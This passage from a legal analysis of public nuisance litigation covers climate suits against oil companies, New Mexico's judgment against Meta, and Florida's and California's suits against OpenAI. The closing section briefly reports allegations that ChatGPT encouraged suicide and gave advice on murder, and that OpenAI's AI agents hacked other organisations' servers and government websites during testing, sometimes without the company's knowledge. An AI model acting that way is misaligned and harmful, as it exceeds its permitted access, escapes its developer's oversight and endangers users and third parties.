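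Other governments built their cases on that possibility. Honolulu and Baltimore sued in state court, and their claims included nuisance and failure to warn. They alleged that oil companies had known for decades that their products were changing the climate, had hidden it, and had paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the science. The companies tried to move these suits to federal court. In Baltimore's case they offered eight grounds for doing so, and the dispute lasted from 2018 until 2023, when the case returned to state court.

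The Hawaii Supreme Court let Honolulu's suit proceed in *Honolulu v. Sunoco* (2023). It accepted that the city was trying to enforce a duty to warn and not to deceive, which oil companies could meet while selling as much fuel as they liked. The US government similarly argued that the plaintiffs "do not allege the violation of a duty not to pollute" in a 2024 brief asking the US Supreme Court not to hear the companies' appeal. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2025. After a change of administration, the government sided with the oil companies.

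In May 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court also ruled, in *Boulder County v. Suncor*, that federal law did not bar a local climate suit. But Boulder's claims are broader. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026), they include nuisance, trespass, conspiracy and unjust enrichment, and they rest on producing and marketing fossil fuels as well as on misleading advertising. This makes it harder for Boulder to argue that its suit is only about deception.

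### Maryland sides with the companies

In *Mayor & City Council of Baltimore v. B.P. P.L.C* (Booth, 2026), Maryland's supreme court rejected suits by Baltimore, Annapolis and Anne Arundel County. It was the first state supreme court to affirm the complete dismissal of a climate nuisance suit against energy companies, according to Jones Day's *Maryland Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal of State Climate Change Suits* (2026).

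Baltimore said in its complaint that it did not want to hold the 26 companies liable for their own emissions or to restrain their business. Booth thought this wording made no difference. Every injury the city described, from flooded streets to illness in heat waves, came from worldwide emissions, and the complaint used the word "emissions" 115 times. A large enough damages award can also change a company's conduct as effectively as a court order. She therefore treated the suits as attempts to regulate pollution far outside Maryland and followed the Second Circuit's three steps.

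That left the question of whether Congress had given the states authority to bring such claims. The Clean Air Act has a *saving clause*, which preserves certain state powers and common law rights. Booth interpreted it in light of *International Paper v. Ouellette*, a 1987 Supreme Court case about a similar clause in the Clean Water Act. A paper mill on the New York side of Lake Champlain had polluted the water along the Vermont shore. The Court held that the Vermont landowners could sue for nuisance, but only under the law of New York, where the pollution came from. Otherwise, every state along a waterway could impose its own standard on the same mill.

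This rule is hard to apply to a greenhouse gas suit because the emissions come from everywhere. Booth thought this increased the danger of conflicting state standards. Justice Killough, dissenting, thought it showed that the rule did not fit such a case. The paper mill's owner had discharged waste through a pipe under a federal permit, whereas Baltimore was suing companies over what they had concealed. He wrote that the Clean Air Act "regulates emissions, not honesty". He compared the case to suits by smokers, in which the Supreme Court had let fraud claims against tobacco companies proceed even though a federal statute regulated the warnings on cigarette packets.

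Killough has the better argument about the wrong the cities alleged, because an oil company could avoid liability for deception by telling the truth, without producing any less oil. Booth has a good point about the damages. The cities wanted the companies to pay for the effects of climate change generally, not just for the part that deception had caused, and damages that large would work much like a charge on emissions. A court could have met this objection by limiting the damages instead of dismissing the suits before anyone had produced evidence.

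Five of the seven justices agreed that federal law barred the claims. Booth also held that the claims would have failed under Maryland law anyway. In an opioid case the day before, she had ruled that governments could not recover damages for public nuisance. She rejected abatement because no Maryland law gave a city power to stop conduct on the other side of the world. She assumed, without deciding, that the public might have a right to be free from the effects of climate change.

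The failure-to-warn claims also failed. Maryland's courts require a fairly close connection between a company and the people it must protect. In an earlier case, they had held that a drug maker owed no duty to a motorist killed by a driver who had taken its insulin. Booth concluded that the cities were asking for a duty "to warn the entire human race", which would stretch tort law beyond manageable limits.

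A company can warn many people at once by publishing what it knows, so the size of the audience alone is not much of an obstacle. Booth's more practical objection was that even if the companies had put warnings on all the fuel they sold in Maryland, and everyone there had heeded them, the difference to the climate would have been "a drop in the bucket". Customers elsewhere would have kept burning fuel, and Baltimore would still have flooded.

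### Boulder's case in the US Supreme Court

Maryland's court did not wait for the US Supreme Court, which had agreed to hear the Boulder case a month earlier, on 23 February 2026. One of Booth's reasons was that the justices might find it useful to see a state court disagree with the Colorado and Hawaii courts.

The companies asked the Court whether federal law rules out state claims for injuries from the effects of interstate and international emissions on the climate. The Court also asked whether it has jurisdiction, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. The Court can normally review a state court's decision only after a final judgment, and Boulder's case has not yet gone to trial. The justices could therefore send the case back without answering the main question.

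The Court heard argument on 5 October 2026, with the federal government supporting the companies, and had not ruled by early December. More than two dozen similar claims may depend on the outcome, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). Justice Alito is not taking part. If the other eight justices split evenly, the Colorado court's decision will stand without setting a national precedent.

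Reports of the argument suggest that neither side has a safe majority. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* reported that the justices seemed reluctant to hold that the Constitution itself forbids such suits, but also doubted that the suits could be sustained. Whitehurst and Daly's *Supreme Court weighs local governments' climate change lawsuits* reported that key justices worried about a flood of litigation. But the justices also had trouble explaining how climate suits differ from the tobacco and opioid cases, according to Law360's *Justices Fret Any Climate Tort Ruling Will Open Pandora's Box*. A broad ruling for the oil companies could therefore help the makers of other products that people use across state lines.

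The EPA has weakened a premise of the companies' case. In February 2026 it withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and concluded that the Clean Air Act had never authorised it to regulate these gases to address climate change. In its 2011 decision, the Supreme Court had assumed that the Act gave the agency this authority. If the EPA is right, it is hard to see how the Act could have displaced any other law. Killough complained that Maryland's ruling and the EPA's withdrawal together left nobody able to deal with the problem. Opponents have challenged the withdrawal in court. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *EPA's Climate Retreat Sidelined As Justices Weigh State Torts* doubt that the withdrawal will sway the justices.

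### A nuisance claim that depends on warnings

In 2004 the states alleged that the power companies' carbon dioxide was itself the nuisance, so they did not need to show that the companies had hidden anything. By 2018 concealment had become central to these claims. In its complaint, Anne Arundel County blamed its injuries on four kinds of conduct: selling fuel while failing to warn of the threat to the climate, promoting it while hiding its hazards, running campaigns to deceive the public, and failing to pursue safer alternatives. The first three could also support a failure-to-warn claim, and the county brought two such claims on the same facts.

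The change helped governments answer the preemption argument, but it brought back a difficulty that public nuisance usually avoids. If the wrong is concealment, someone has to estimate how much less fuel the world would have burned had it known the truth. Robert Castorina's New York asbestos case raised the same problem about whether one person would have heeded a warning, but the climate cases raise it about everyone who has bought fuel since the 1960s.

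The governments can point to California's lead paint decision, which let the judge infer that some people had followed the advertisements. That inference seems harder to draw for petrol, because a householder in 1930 could easily buy a different paint, while a commuter in 1990 who learned the truth about petrol may have had no other way to get to work.

The danger also became public knowledge fairly early. Scientists were warning Congress about it in the 1980s, and governments signed a treaty on it in 1992. More than half of all carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have occurred since 1990, which is some evidence that information alone does not change much. The governments suing the companies answer that the companies paid to make the warnings look doubtful, so nobody knows how the public would have responded to a clear message.

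Justice Gould, who agreed with Booth but wrote separately, divided the alleged deception by its audience. Some was aimed at consumers. For example, BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", and Exxon advertised fuel made from algae while spending 0.2% of its capital on low-carbon energy. The rest was aimed at lawmakers and regulators, who might otherwise have adopted stricter controls.

The claim that deceiving lawmakers made a large difference is more plausible, because a tax or a limit on emissions affects everyone, including people who never see an advertisement, but it is also much harder to prove. Gould pointed out that a jury would have to decide what Congress would have enacted, what the EPA would have required, and how the rest of the world would have reacted before it could consider how consumers would have behaved and what would have happened to Baltimore. The First Amendment also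 protects much lobbying from liability, so a court might not let the jury consider the lobbying at all.

Oklahoma's highest court would probably treat this nuisance claim as a failure-to-warn claim, as it did with the state's suit against Johnson & Johnson. That objection is stronger here. J&J had given doctors specific bad advice, whereas the oil companies are mostly accused of hiding or denying a danger, which is close to what failure-to-warn law already covers.

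### Causation when everyone contributes

The governments have to prove both that the companies' fuel contributed to local harm and that the companies' deception increased the use of that fuel. Scientists have made a lot of progress on the first.

Under the ordinary test of causation, a defendant caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without the defendant. This test would excuse every oil company and every other emitter, because the sea would have risen almost as much if any one of them had never existed. The substantial factor test exists partly to avoid this result.

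Liability then depends on how large a company's share of emissions is. In a 2014 study in *Climatic Change*, Richard Heede used production records to trace 63% of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 fossil fuel and cement producers. Chevron had the largest share of any company, at about 3.5%. More data won't settle whether 3.5% of a worldwide problem is substantial, because that is a judgment about responsibility. But California's courts require only that a share be more than negligible, a standard that Chevron meets and a single motorist would not.

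Heede's figures count all the emissions from burning a company's products, although its customers produced most of them. Someone could just as well assign the same ton of carbon dioxide to the power station that burned the coal or to the household that used the electricity. The plaintiffs who sued power companies in 2004 and those who sued oil companies in 2018 therefore divided up the same kind of harm in different ways. The figures also don't show what would have happened if a company had produced less. A competitor might well have sold the oil instead.

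Attribution science connects emissions to particular harms. Researchers use climate models to compare the actual world to a simulated one with lower emissions, and then estimate how much more likely or severe the emissions made a heat wave or flood. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin extended this method to individual companies and the economic losses from their emissions. They removed one company's emissions at a time from their model, calculated how much cooler the hottest days would have been, and used past economic data to calculate the cost of the extra heat. They estimated that emissions from Chevron's products caused $791 billion to $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat worldwide between 1991 and 2020.

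The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, and a court would need a figure for one county, which would usually be less certain than a figure for the whole world. Still, the work answers one of the objections that defeated Baltimore. Booth stressed that greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere and nobody can trace them to their source, and the cities' own complaints conceded this. But a ton of carbon dioxide has practically the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so a court can reasonably estimate a company's share of the warming from its share of the emissions, without tracing the gases. In this respect, responsibility is easier to divide for climate change than for opioid addiction, where Baltimore's trial judge had to rely on his own judgment for several of the percentages.

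The second link has no comparable science behind it, and it could greatly change how much a company owes. Suppose that a county spends $100 million on flood defences, that climate change accounts for half of the need, and that one company's fuel produced 3.5% of historical emissions. If the wrong is emitting, or selling the fuel, the company's share of the bill is $1.75 million. If the wrong is deception, and a tenth of those emissions would not have happened without it, the share falls to $175,000. Research can estimate how much of the need is due to climate change and how much of the emissions came from the company's fuel, but any figure for the emissions caused by deception would currently be little better than a guess.

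A court could avoid these small sums by making each company responsible for the whole cost, as California did with the lead paint makers. That seems very hard to defend when a defendant's products account for a few per cent of the emissions and most of the other contributors are beyond the court's reach. Killough accepted that causation would be hard for the cities to prove, but he thought they should have to prove it after gathering evidence, and that the difficulty was not a reason to dismiss the case at the start.

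Gould made the more basic objection that liability in tort depends on whether a defendant's act created a foreseeable risk to someone, and no single sale of fuel creates such a risk to any identifiable person. That is true, but the cities were suing over fifty years of sales. Courts have long held factories liable for polluting a river together, even when the waste from one factory alone would have done little harm. Climate change is harder because almost the whole world contributes to it, and no earlier case involved anywhere near that many contributors.

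### New Zealand's courts and Parliament

New Zealand's Supreme Court left that difficulty for a trial judge to consider. Mike Smith, a Māori climate campaigner with interests in coastal land, had sued several large companies, including the dairy cooperative Fonterra, Genesis Energy, Z Energy and New Zealand Steel, over their emissions. He claimed public nuisance, negligence and a proposed new tort of damaging the climate system. The Court of Appeal had dismissed all three claims, largely because it thought climate change called for national regulation instead of private lawsuits.

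In *Smith v. Fonterra* (2024), New Zealand's Supreme Court unanimously restored Smith's claims. It held only that they were not so plainly hopeless that a court should reject them without evidence. The judges drew on nineteenth-century cases about rivers that several polluters had fouled together. They also held that New Zealand's climate legislation had not excluded tort claims. Smith could therefore base his nuisance claim on emissions, as the American plaintiffs did in 2004, without recasting it as a claim about deception. New Zealand also has no federal system that could have blocked the claim.

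The trial was due in 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Polluters to Win Protection Against Legal Action in New Zealand* (2026), but it will no longer decide those claims. On 18 August 2026 Parliament voted 67 to 53, along coalition lines, to bar courts from finding anyone liable in tort for the climate effects of greenhouse gas emissions, according to Columbia Law School's *New Zealand Legislates Away Climate Tort, Part I*. Linklaters' *New Zealand introduces statutory bar on climate change related tort* reported that the bar covers new and existing kinds of tort, applies to cases already under way, and provides no compensation. Verfassungsblog's *New Zealand's Shameful Climate Tort Law* (2026) called it the first national law to rule out such liability comprehensively.

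The justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, argued in the New Zealand National Party's *Government clarifies climate change tort law* (2026) that Smith's case was creating uncertainty for business and risked producing a second set of rules that contradicted Parliament's. New Zealand already has a 2050 target and national emissions budgets. A court order requiring Fonterra to cut its emissions faster could upset these plans, and the judge who made it would not be accountable to voters. The campaign group ClientEarth said the government had introduced the law after lobbying by the companies Smith was suing. Magsig and Austin (2026), in *Changing climate law to prevent civil cases 'removes a key protection'*, objected that the change would also prevent tort law from curbing climate harm in future.

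The argument for leaving climate change to legislatures is strongest when a plaintiff asks a court to decide how much a company may emit. That decision affects energy prices, jobs and relations with other countries, and a legislature can revise it as conditions change, so even someone who wants much lower emissions can fairly easily accept the US Supreme Court's 2011 ruling. The argument is weaker when a plaintiff wants compensation for deception, because courts routinely decide who lied and who lost money as a result.

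New Zealand's experience also weakens the claim that courts must refuse these cases to protect the legislature's role. The Supreme Court let Smith's suit go ahead, and Parliament stopped it two and a half years later. A legislature that dislikes a nuisance claim can abolish it, as Ohio's did for claims about products, but a plaintiff turned away by a court cannot make the legislature act. Relying on legislatures to step in has a drawback, because large companies are usually better placed than flooded villages to get a law passed.

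Vermont and New York have acted in the other direction, passing "climate superfund" laws in 2024 that charge large fossil fuel producers for the cost of adapting to climate change, in proportion to their past emissions. A state using such a law doesn't have to prove deception or show that a warning would have changed anything, and the legislature rather than a judge decides what counts as a large enough share. These laws still face the objection that one state is charging companies for emissions all over the world. A federal judge has already set the laws back, according to Law360's *High Court Case Looms Over State Climate Superfund Fights*, though the Supreme Court's decision in Boulder's case may matter more.

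## Social media: public nuisance claims over a digital service

In August 2026 a New Mexico judge held that Facebook and Instagram had contributed to a public nuisance by harming children, and he ordered Meta, which owns both, to alter them. Meta can quickly change Instagram for every user, whereas an oil company cannot take back petrol it has already sold. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post, gave Meta a defence that paint and drug companies lacked. The First Amendment also matters more here because Meta's product consists largely of other people's speech, whereas in the earlier cases it came up mainly as a defence of advertising.

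### One lawsuit and two trials

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, and Judge Bryan Biedscheid split the case in two. A jury heard the claim under the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, between 2 February and 24 March 2026. The jury found that Meta had broken the Act 75,000 times by misrepresenting the risks of its platforms to young people. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalties came to $375 million, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

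To count the violations, the jurors had to decide how many New Mexicans under 18 used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. Robert Castorina's asbestos claim had failed on much the same question, but here the jury answered it for a whole state's minors. The penalties punish Meta but do not compensate anyone it harmed.

Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury from 4 to 22 May and ruled on 6 August. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, on top of the penalties, and to change its platforms for young New Mexicans for five years. The state had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). Meta said it would appeal (KSL, *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*).

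Consumer protection law has produced much more money in New Mexico than public nuisance. In October 2026, another judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case over misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Jurors had found almost 44 million violations of the Unfair Practices Act (Hendricks 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

### Private screens and public schools

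Like the paint companies, Meta argued that it had not interfered with a public right, such as access to air or water. It also compared itself to a polluting factory. A court could order the factory to stop its emissions, Meta said, but could not close it or make it pay for illnesses its smoke had not caused. Biedscheid accepted the comparison but used it against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its goods, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as its smoke, which had spread into schools, hospitals and police work.

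A state education official testified that every school superintendent in New Mexico had reported problems with social media. A psychiatrist described children in crisis sleeping in emergency room hallways while they waited for beds. The most specific evidence came from the police, and it concerned a burden that Meta's own procedure causes. About three-quarters of Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation require officers to get a warrant before reading them, because nobody at Meta has reviewed them first.

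The argument about schools and hospitals is too broad to stand alone. Lead poisoning and opioid addiction also fill hospitals and disrupt classrooms, so the same reasoning would have supplied the public right that courts in Rhode Island and Oklahoma found missing. Biedscheid's second ground was New Mexico's nuisance statute, which separately covers anything "injurious to public health, safety, morals or welfare". He also cited a 1940 decision in which the state's Supreme Court treated the unskilled practice of medicine as a public nuisance, although it obstructed no shared resource. This second ground is firmer, but it helps governments less in states with narrower law.

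A health scientist called by the state estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern caused by social media. He used a 2023 survey of the state's students and adjusted for other influences that it recorded. Meta's experts replied that research has not definitively shown that social media causes such harm. A survey taken at one time cannot by itself show whether heavy use makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers use social media more. The state's other experts tried to address this with studies that followed teenagers over time and experiments in which people cut back on social media.

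The estimate also covered all social media, and American teenagers are more likely to use YouTube or TikTok daily than Instagram. Biedscheid followed California's lead paint decision and held Meta liable as a substantial contributor, whatever its rivals had done.

The evidence on sexual exploitation was more direct because Meta had studied its own features. A 2019 internal document reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers were teenagers. In 2020 an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that violated Meta's rules.

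### Separating design from content

Under Section 230, a platform may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. Courts decide whether a claim treats a company this way by looking at where its alleged duty comes from. Section 230 bars the claim if Meta could perform the duty only by editing or removing users' posts, but the claim can usually proceed if Meta could perform it by changing something it built itself.

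Biedscheid found no binding New Mexico authority on such claims and relied on three decisions from elsewhere. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let a claim proceed over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, in an app that rewarded users for unspecified achievements. In 2025, Nevada's Supreme Court allowed a claim that TikTok had designed its app to keep children on it for as long as possible. The Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who accidentally hanged herself after TikTok's algorithm showed her a "Blackout Challenge" video. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity, which Section 230 did not protect.

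*Anderson* can both help and hurt a government that wants to change an algorithm. If recommending a video is the platform's own expression, Section 230 may not protect the platform, but its First Amendment defense becomes stronger. Biedscheid cited the case when he held Meta liable, but he declined to order changes to its content algorithms because such an order would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. His remedies mostly address the platform's design rather than its content.

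| Feature | Biedscheid's view | What he ordered for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Push notifications | Barely connected to content | None from 10 pm to 7 am or during school hours, with exceptions such as messages from connected users |
| Counts of likes | Meta's own addition to users' posts | Hidden unless a parent agrees |
| Suggesting children's accounts to adults | The most serious source of exploitation | No such suggestions to unconnected adults |
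| Infinite scroll and autoplay | Addictive, but they affect how users see content | No change |
| Algorithms that recommend content | They can create harmful feedback loops, but they determine what users see | No change |

The distinction between design and content works well for notifications, because a phone that buzzes at 2 am disturbs a child's sleep whatever the message is. It is harder to maintain for infinite scroll. An endless feed of dull posts would keep hardly anyone awake, so the harm comes from the design and the content together.

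The ruling also holds Meta liable for features that Biedscheid thought he could not order it to change. If Section 230 prevents a court from banning infinite scroll, it is hard to see why a court may make Meta pay for the harm infinite scroll causes. As Maryland's highest court observed about oil companies, having to pay enough money can have the same effect as an order. Biedscheid did not divide the $567 million by feature, so an appeals court that accepted only part of his reasoning would struggle to decide how much to subtract.

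He also limited minors to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day. That limit cuts off lawful posts along with harmful ones, and he did not explain why it raised fewer First Amendment problems than a ban on autoplay. In *Lessons from New Mexico*, Calvert (2026) objects more broadly to judges using nuisance law to redesign services that carry speech.

### Paying for treatment and requiring disclosure

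No New Mexico court seems to have created an abatement fund before, so Biedscheid relied on California's lead paint case and the Fourth Circuit's opioid ruling. He shortened the state's plan from 15 years to five and reduced the amounts to reflect Meta's market share, without stating the percentage he used. Of the money in the fund, $420 million goes to treatment, $90 million to screening and the rest to prevention, referrals and administration.

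The treatment money is vulnerable on appeal. Biedscheid read New Mexico's nuisance statute as allowing only abatement, and therapy for a teenager who is already depressed looks closer to compensation than removing lead paint does. He reasoned that the harm is continuing and that treating it is part of ending it. That is a reasonable reading of abatement, but it could let plaintiffs recast many damages claims as abatement claims.

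Biedscheid also found that Meta's poor disclosure of the risks was "a significant contributing cause" of the nuisance. Oklahoma's highest court had said that nuisance and warning claims should not overlap, but in New Mexico the missing warnings helped to prove the nuisance. Meta must show minors a banner linking to safety information at least once a week, and adults at least once a month. It must also show new users under 18 an information screen every day for their first 30 days.

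These disclosures are supposed to address the features that the judge left alone. But he had also found that, for many users, the design makes it "irresistibly compelling to start scrolling". The disclosures may help a parent set limits, but they are unlikely to do much for a 14-year-old who already wants to stop and can't.

### The states' settlement and the school districts' claims

Twenty days after the New Mexico ruling, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general during a federal trial in Oakland. It agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if rivals adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement within hours, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. New Mexico and Florida are not listed as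 participants, and Texas reached a separate agreement, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture*.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes Meta will make. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 am, which only a parent can lift. Meta will hide counts of likes, ban cosmetic surgery filters for minors and let them choose a feed that an algorithm has not personalised. An independent auditor will check compliance.

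Some of these terms go further than Biedscheid's order. He had refused to order changes to the feed or appoint a monitor, and had worried that strict rules for one company would send teenagers to its competitors. The settlement addresses this concern by tightening the time limits if other platforms agree to similar terms. Because Meta consented, no court had to decide whether the First Amendment would have allowed a judge to impose these terms. Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) reports the criticism that a legislature could never have required some of the changes.

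The settlement is weak evidence for the nuisance theory. The federal case concerned deception, unfair practices and the collection of young children's data, and the roughly $200 billion sought by the states trying it was reason enough to settle. Seven states and the District of Columbia had sued in their own courts in 2023, and those suits included some public nuisance claims, according to RLS Media. All eight joined the settlement, so it also ended nuisance claims that no court had finally decided.

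School districts were not among the settling parties. More than 1,300 of them have filed nuisance suits against social media companies, KSL reported, seeking damages and changes to the platforms. Gonzalez Rogers is handling the consolidated federal litigation, which includes suits by school districts, local governments and children. Her *Order Largely Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) let most of the states' case proceed but narrowed it. The order covered the states' complaints and individuals' consumer protection claims, so it did not decide whether a school district can sue for nuisance.

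The districts can cite Biedscheid's finding that Instagram disrupts public schools, though his ruling does not bind a federal court applying another state's law. Damages may also be harder to win than the abatement he ordered. A district that wants money for extra counsellors has to show that its state allows public bodies to recover such costs. Courts in New Jersey and Maryland have refused to allow it.

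### When the maker still runs the product

The control requirement that helped defeat the Rhode Island and Oklahoma claims is much less of an obstacle here, because Meta still controls Instagram and can immediately change features such as late-night notifications. Biedscheid based liability partly on how Meta's platforms "are currently operated", so the wrongful conduct was still going on when he ruled. Johnson & Johnson, by contrast, had stopped promoting opioids years before its trial.

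A company's knowledge is also easier to prove when its service is still running. The lead paint plaintiffs had to infer what companies knew from old trade documents, but Meta continuously collects data on its users. In 2022 its own researchers reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. If a company learns this and leaves a feature running, it is making a new choice each day, so the objection about punishing conduct from decades ago has much less force.

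Continuing control over a service also makes it easier to warn users. Meta can show a message to every user at any time and revise it as the evidence changes. This control therefore strengthens failure-to-warn claims as well as nuisance claims. A company that lets customers download its software and run it themselves gives up much of this control, so its position is closer to a paint maker's.

Meta controls its service but not its users, who include predators who lie about who they are and children who lie about their ages. Biedscheid nonetheless compared Meta to a shop or bar that can be liable for repeated lawbreaking on its premises. He was especially unimpressed by its arguments about its AI chatbots. Meta said it was surprised that people used them in ways it had not intended, even though it had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers evade its safety tools. He ordered Meta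 to prevent minors from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with the chatbots. Section 230 fits less well as a defence for chatbots, because Meta's own system writes their replies.

A product that changes daily is also hard for a court to supervise. Meta had improved its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit and could have withdrawn the improvements afterwards, so Biedscheid barred it from weakening any required protection for five years without permission from the state or the court. This restriction could keep a safety feature in place after engineers have found a better one. He tried to limit the problem by setting measurable targets, such as a 5% improvement in detecting new child abuse images by the end of the five years.

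Judge Biedscheid's authority also stopped at New Mexico's border, even though Meta runs one service for the whole country. Lawyers quoted in PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* feared that states would impose conflicting rules. Biedscheid considered the same concern when he refused to make Facebook stop using end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. He reasoned that few teenagers in New Mexico use Facebook, while people elsewhere benefit from the privacy.

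## Florida and California's 2026 public nuisance suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, about two months before the New Mexico judge ruled against Meta, and its accusations resemble New Mexico's. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by promising parents a safe service while knowing that it could harm children. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a nuisance claim against OpenAI over AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human help) that attacked other organisations' computers while OpenAI was testing them. His claim has little in common with the suits over paint, painkillers, petrol or Instagram. No court has ruled on either claim, and both states still have to prove their allegations.

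### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in the circuit court for Highlands County. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as able to do nearly anything, from running a 2,000-acre farm to helping people manage their health, and told parents that it "helps keep teens safe by default". The state alleges that ChatGPT has given advice on murder, encouraged suicide, weakened its users' critical thinking and become addictive to minors. Millions of people in Florida use it, including tens of thousands of children under 13. Altman is a defendant partly because he allegedly pushed personally for the release of one version, ChatGPT-4o, without enough safety review.

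The suit has ten counts, all based on the same 171 paragraphs of allegations. Four are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's consumer protection law. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

In Count VIII, on failure to warn, Florida alleges that OpenAI never told users that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence unprompted, or that it could cause cognitive decline and addiction in teenagers. In Count X, on public nuisance, the state relies on the conduct described in the nine earlier counts and adds that OpenAI behaved unreasonably because it "failed to warn of risks that Defendants knew rendered ChatGPT unsafe". Six of the ten counts include an alleged failure to warn.

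Oklahoma's highest court reversed the opioid judgment partly because it thought that nuisance and warning claims should not overlap, and Florida's lawyers have made the overlap explicit. A Florida judge who agreed with Oklahoma's majority would find plenty of reasons in Count X to dismiss it. But Florida would still have nine other counts, including product liability claims of the kind that Oklahoma's majority considered the proper route. Oklahoma had dropped fraud and its other claims before trial, so it had nothing left when nuisance failed.

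Another advantage of the nuisance count is that Florida does not have to work out whom a warning would have helped. It has to show that OpenAI's conduct harmed the community. Uthmeier brings the warning claim, Count VIII, under his office's power to sue in the public interest, not for any injured user, and the count does not identify anyone who would have acted differently after a warning. Some of the harms fit a warning claim badly. The suit refers to two shootings whose alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. A man planning a shooting would be very unlikely to stop using ChatGPT because of a notice that it might help him, and his victims had no reason to read the notice. A warning could have made more difference to the parents of a depressed teenager, who might have taken the app off her phone.

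The most doubtful part of Florida's claim is that the community suffered a harm of its own. The state defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health" and alleges interference with public rights to health, safety and peace. Courts in Oklahoma and Maryland refused to recognise rights that broad in opioid cases. The judge in New Mexico's opioid case was more receptive, but he could rely on a statute that specifically mentions public health. Florida invokes two nuisance statutes as well as the common law, so its claim will depend largely on how its courts interpret them.

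Control should be easier to prove, although Florida pleads it inconsistently. In the product liability counts, Florida describes ChatGPT as defective "when it leaves Defendants' control", the usual wording for goods such as paint. Elsewhere it alleges that OpenAI operates, maintains and manages ChatGPT. Plaintiffs may plead alternatives, but describing ChatGPT as a service that OpenAI continues to operate is more accurate and more useful for a nuisance claim. OpenAI, like Meta, can change its service for every user.

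OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the alleged gunmen to seek real-world support. It also said it trains its models to be safe and that they decline to help in some conversations, according to eWeek's *Florida Sues OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns*. If conversation records confirm this, they will weaken the claim that ChatGPT helped cause the shootings. But a chatbot can recommend counselling and still answer a practical question about an attack, so both accounts may be partly true. Any surviving records would at least show what ChatGPT wrote, whereas nobody in the lead paint case could reconstruct what each householder had read.

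### To federal court and back

OpenAI moved Florida's case to a federal court in Fort Pierce, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. OpenAI argued that the case raised a question of federal law because Florida accuses it of collecting data from young children in breach of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida's lawyers seem to have expected the move, since they had written in the complaint that they were making no federal claims and were citing federal statutes only to show what Florida law required. On 10 July they asked Cannon to send the case back to state court, and they called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

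By 28 September the case was back in Highlands County, where Uthmeier filed his next motion, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The move to federal court and back took less than four months, compared with about five years in Baltimore's climate suit. A Florida state judge will now interpret the state's nuisance law, so no federal court has to predict how Florida's courts would interpret it, as one had to for West Virginia's law.

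### Florida's request to stop new models

Uthmeier's September motion asks for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI and Altman, while the case continues, from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Uthmeier contends that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that his evidence includes incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked into other organisations' servers and government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge.

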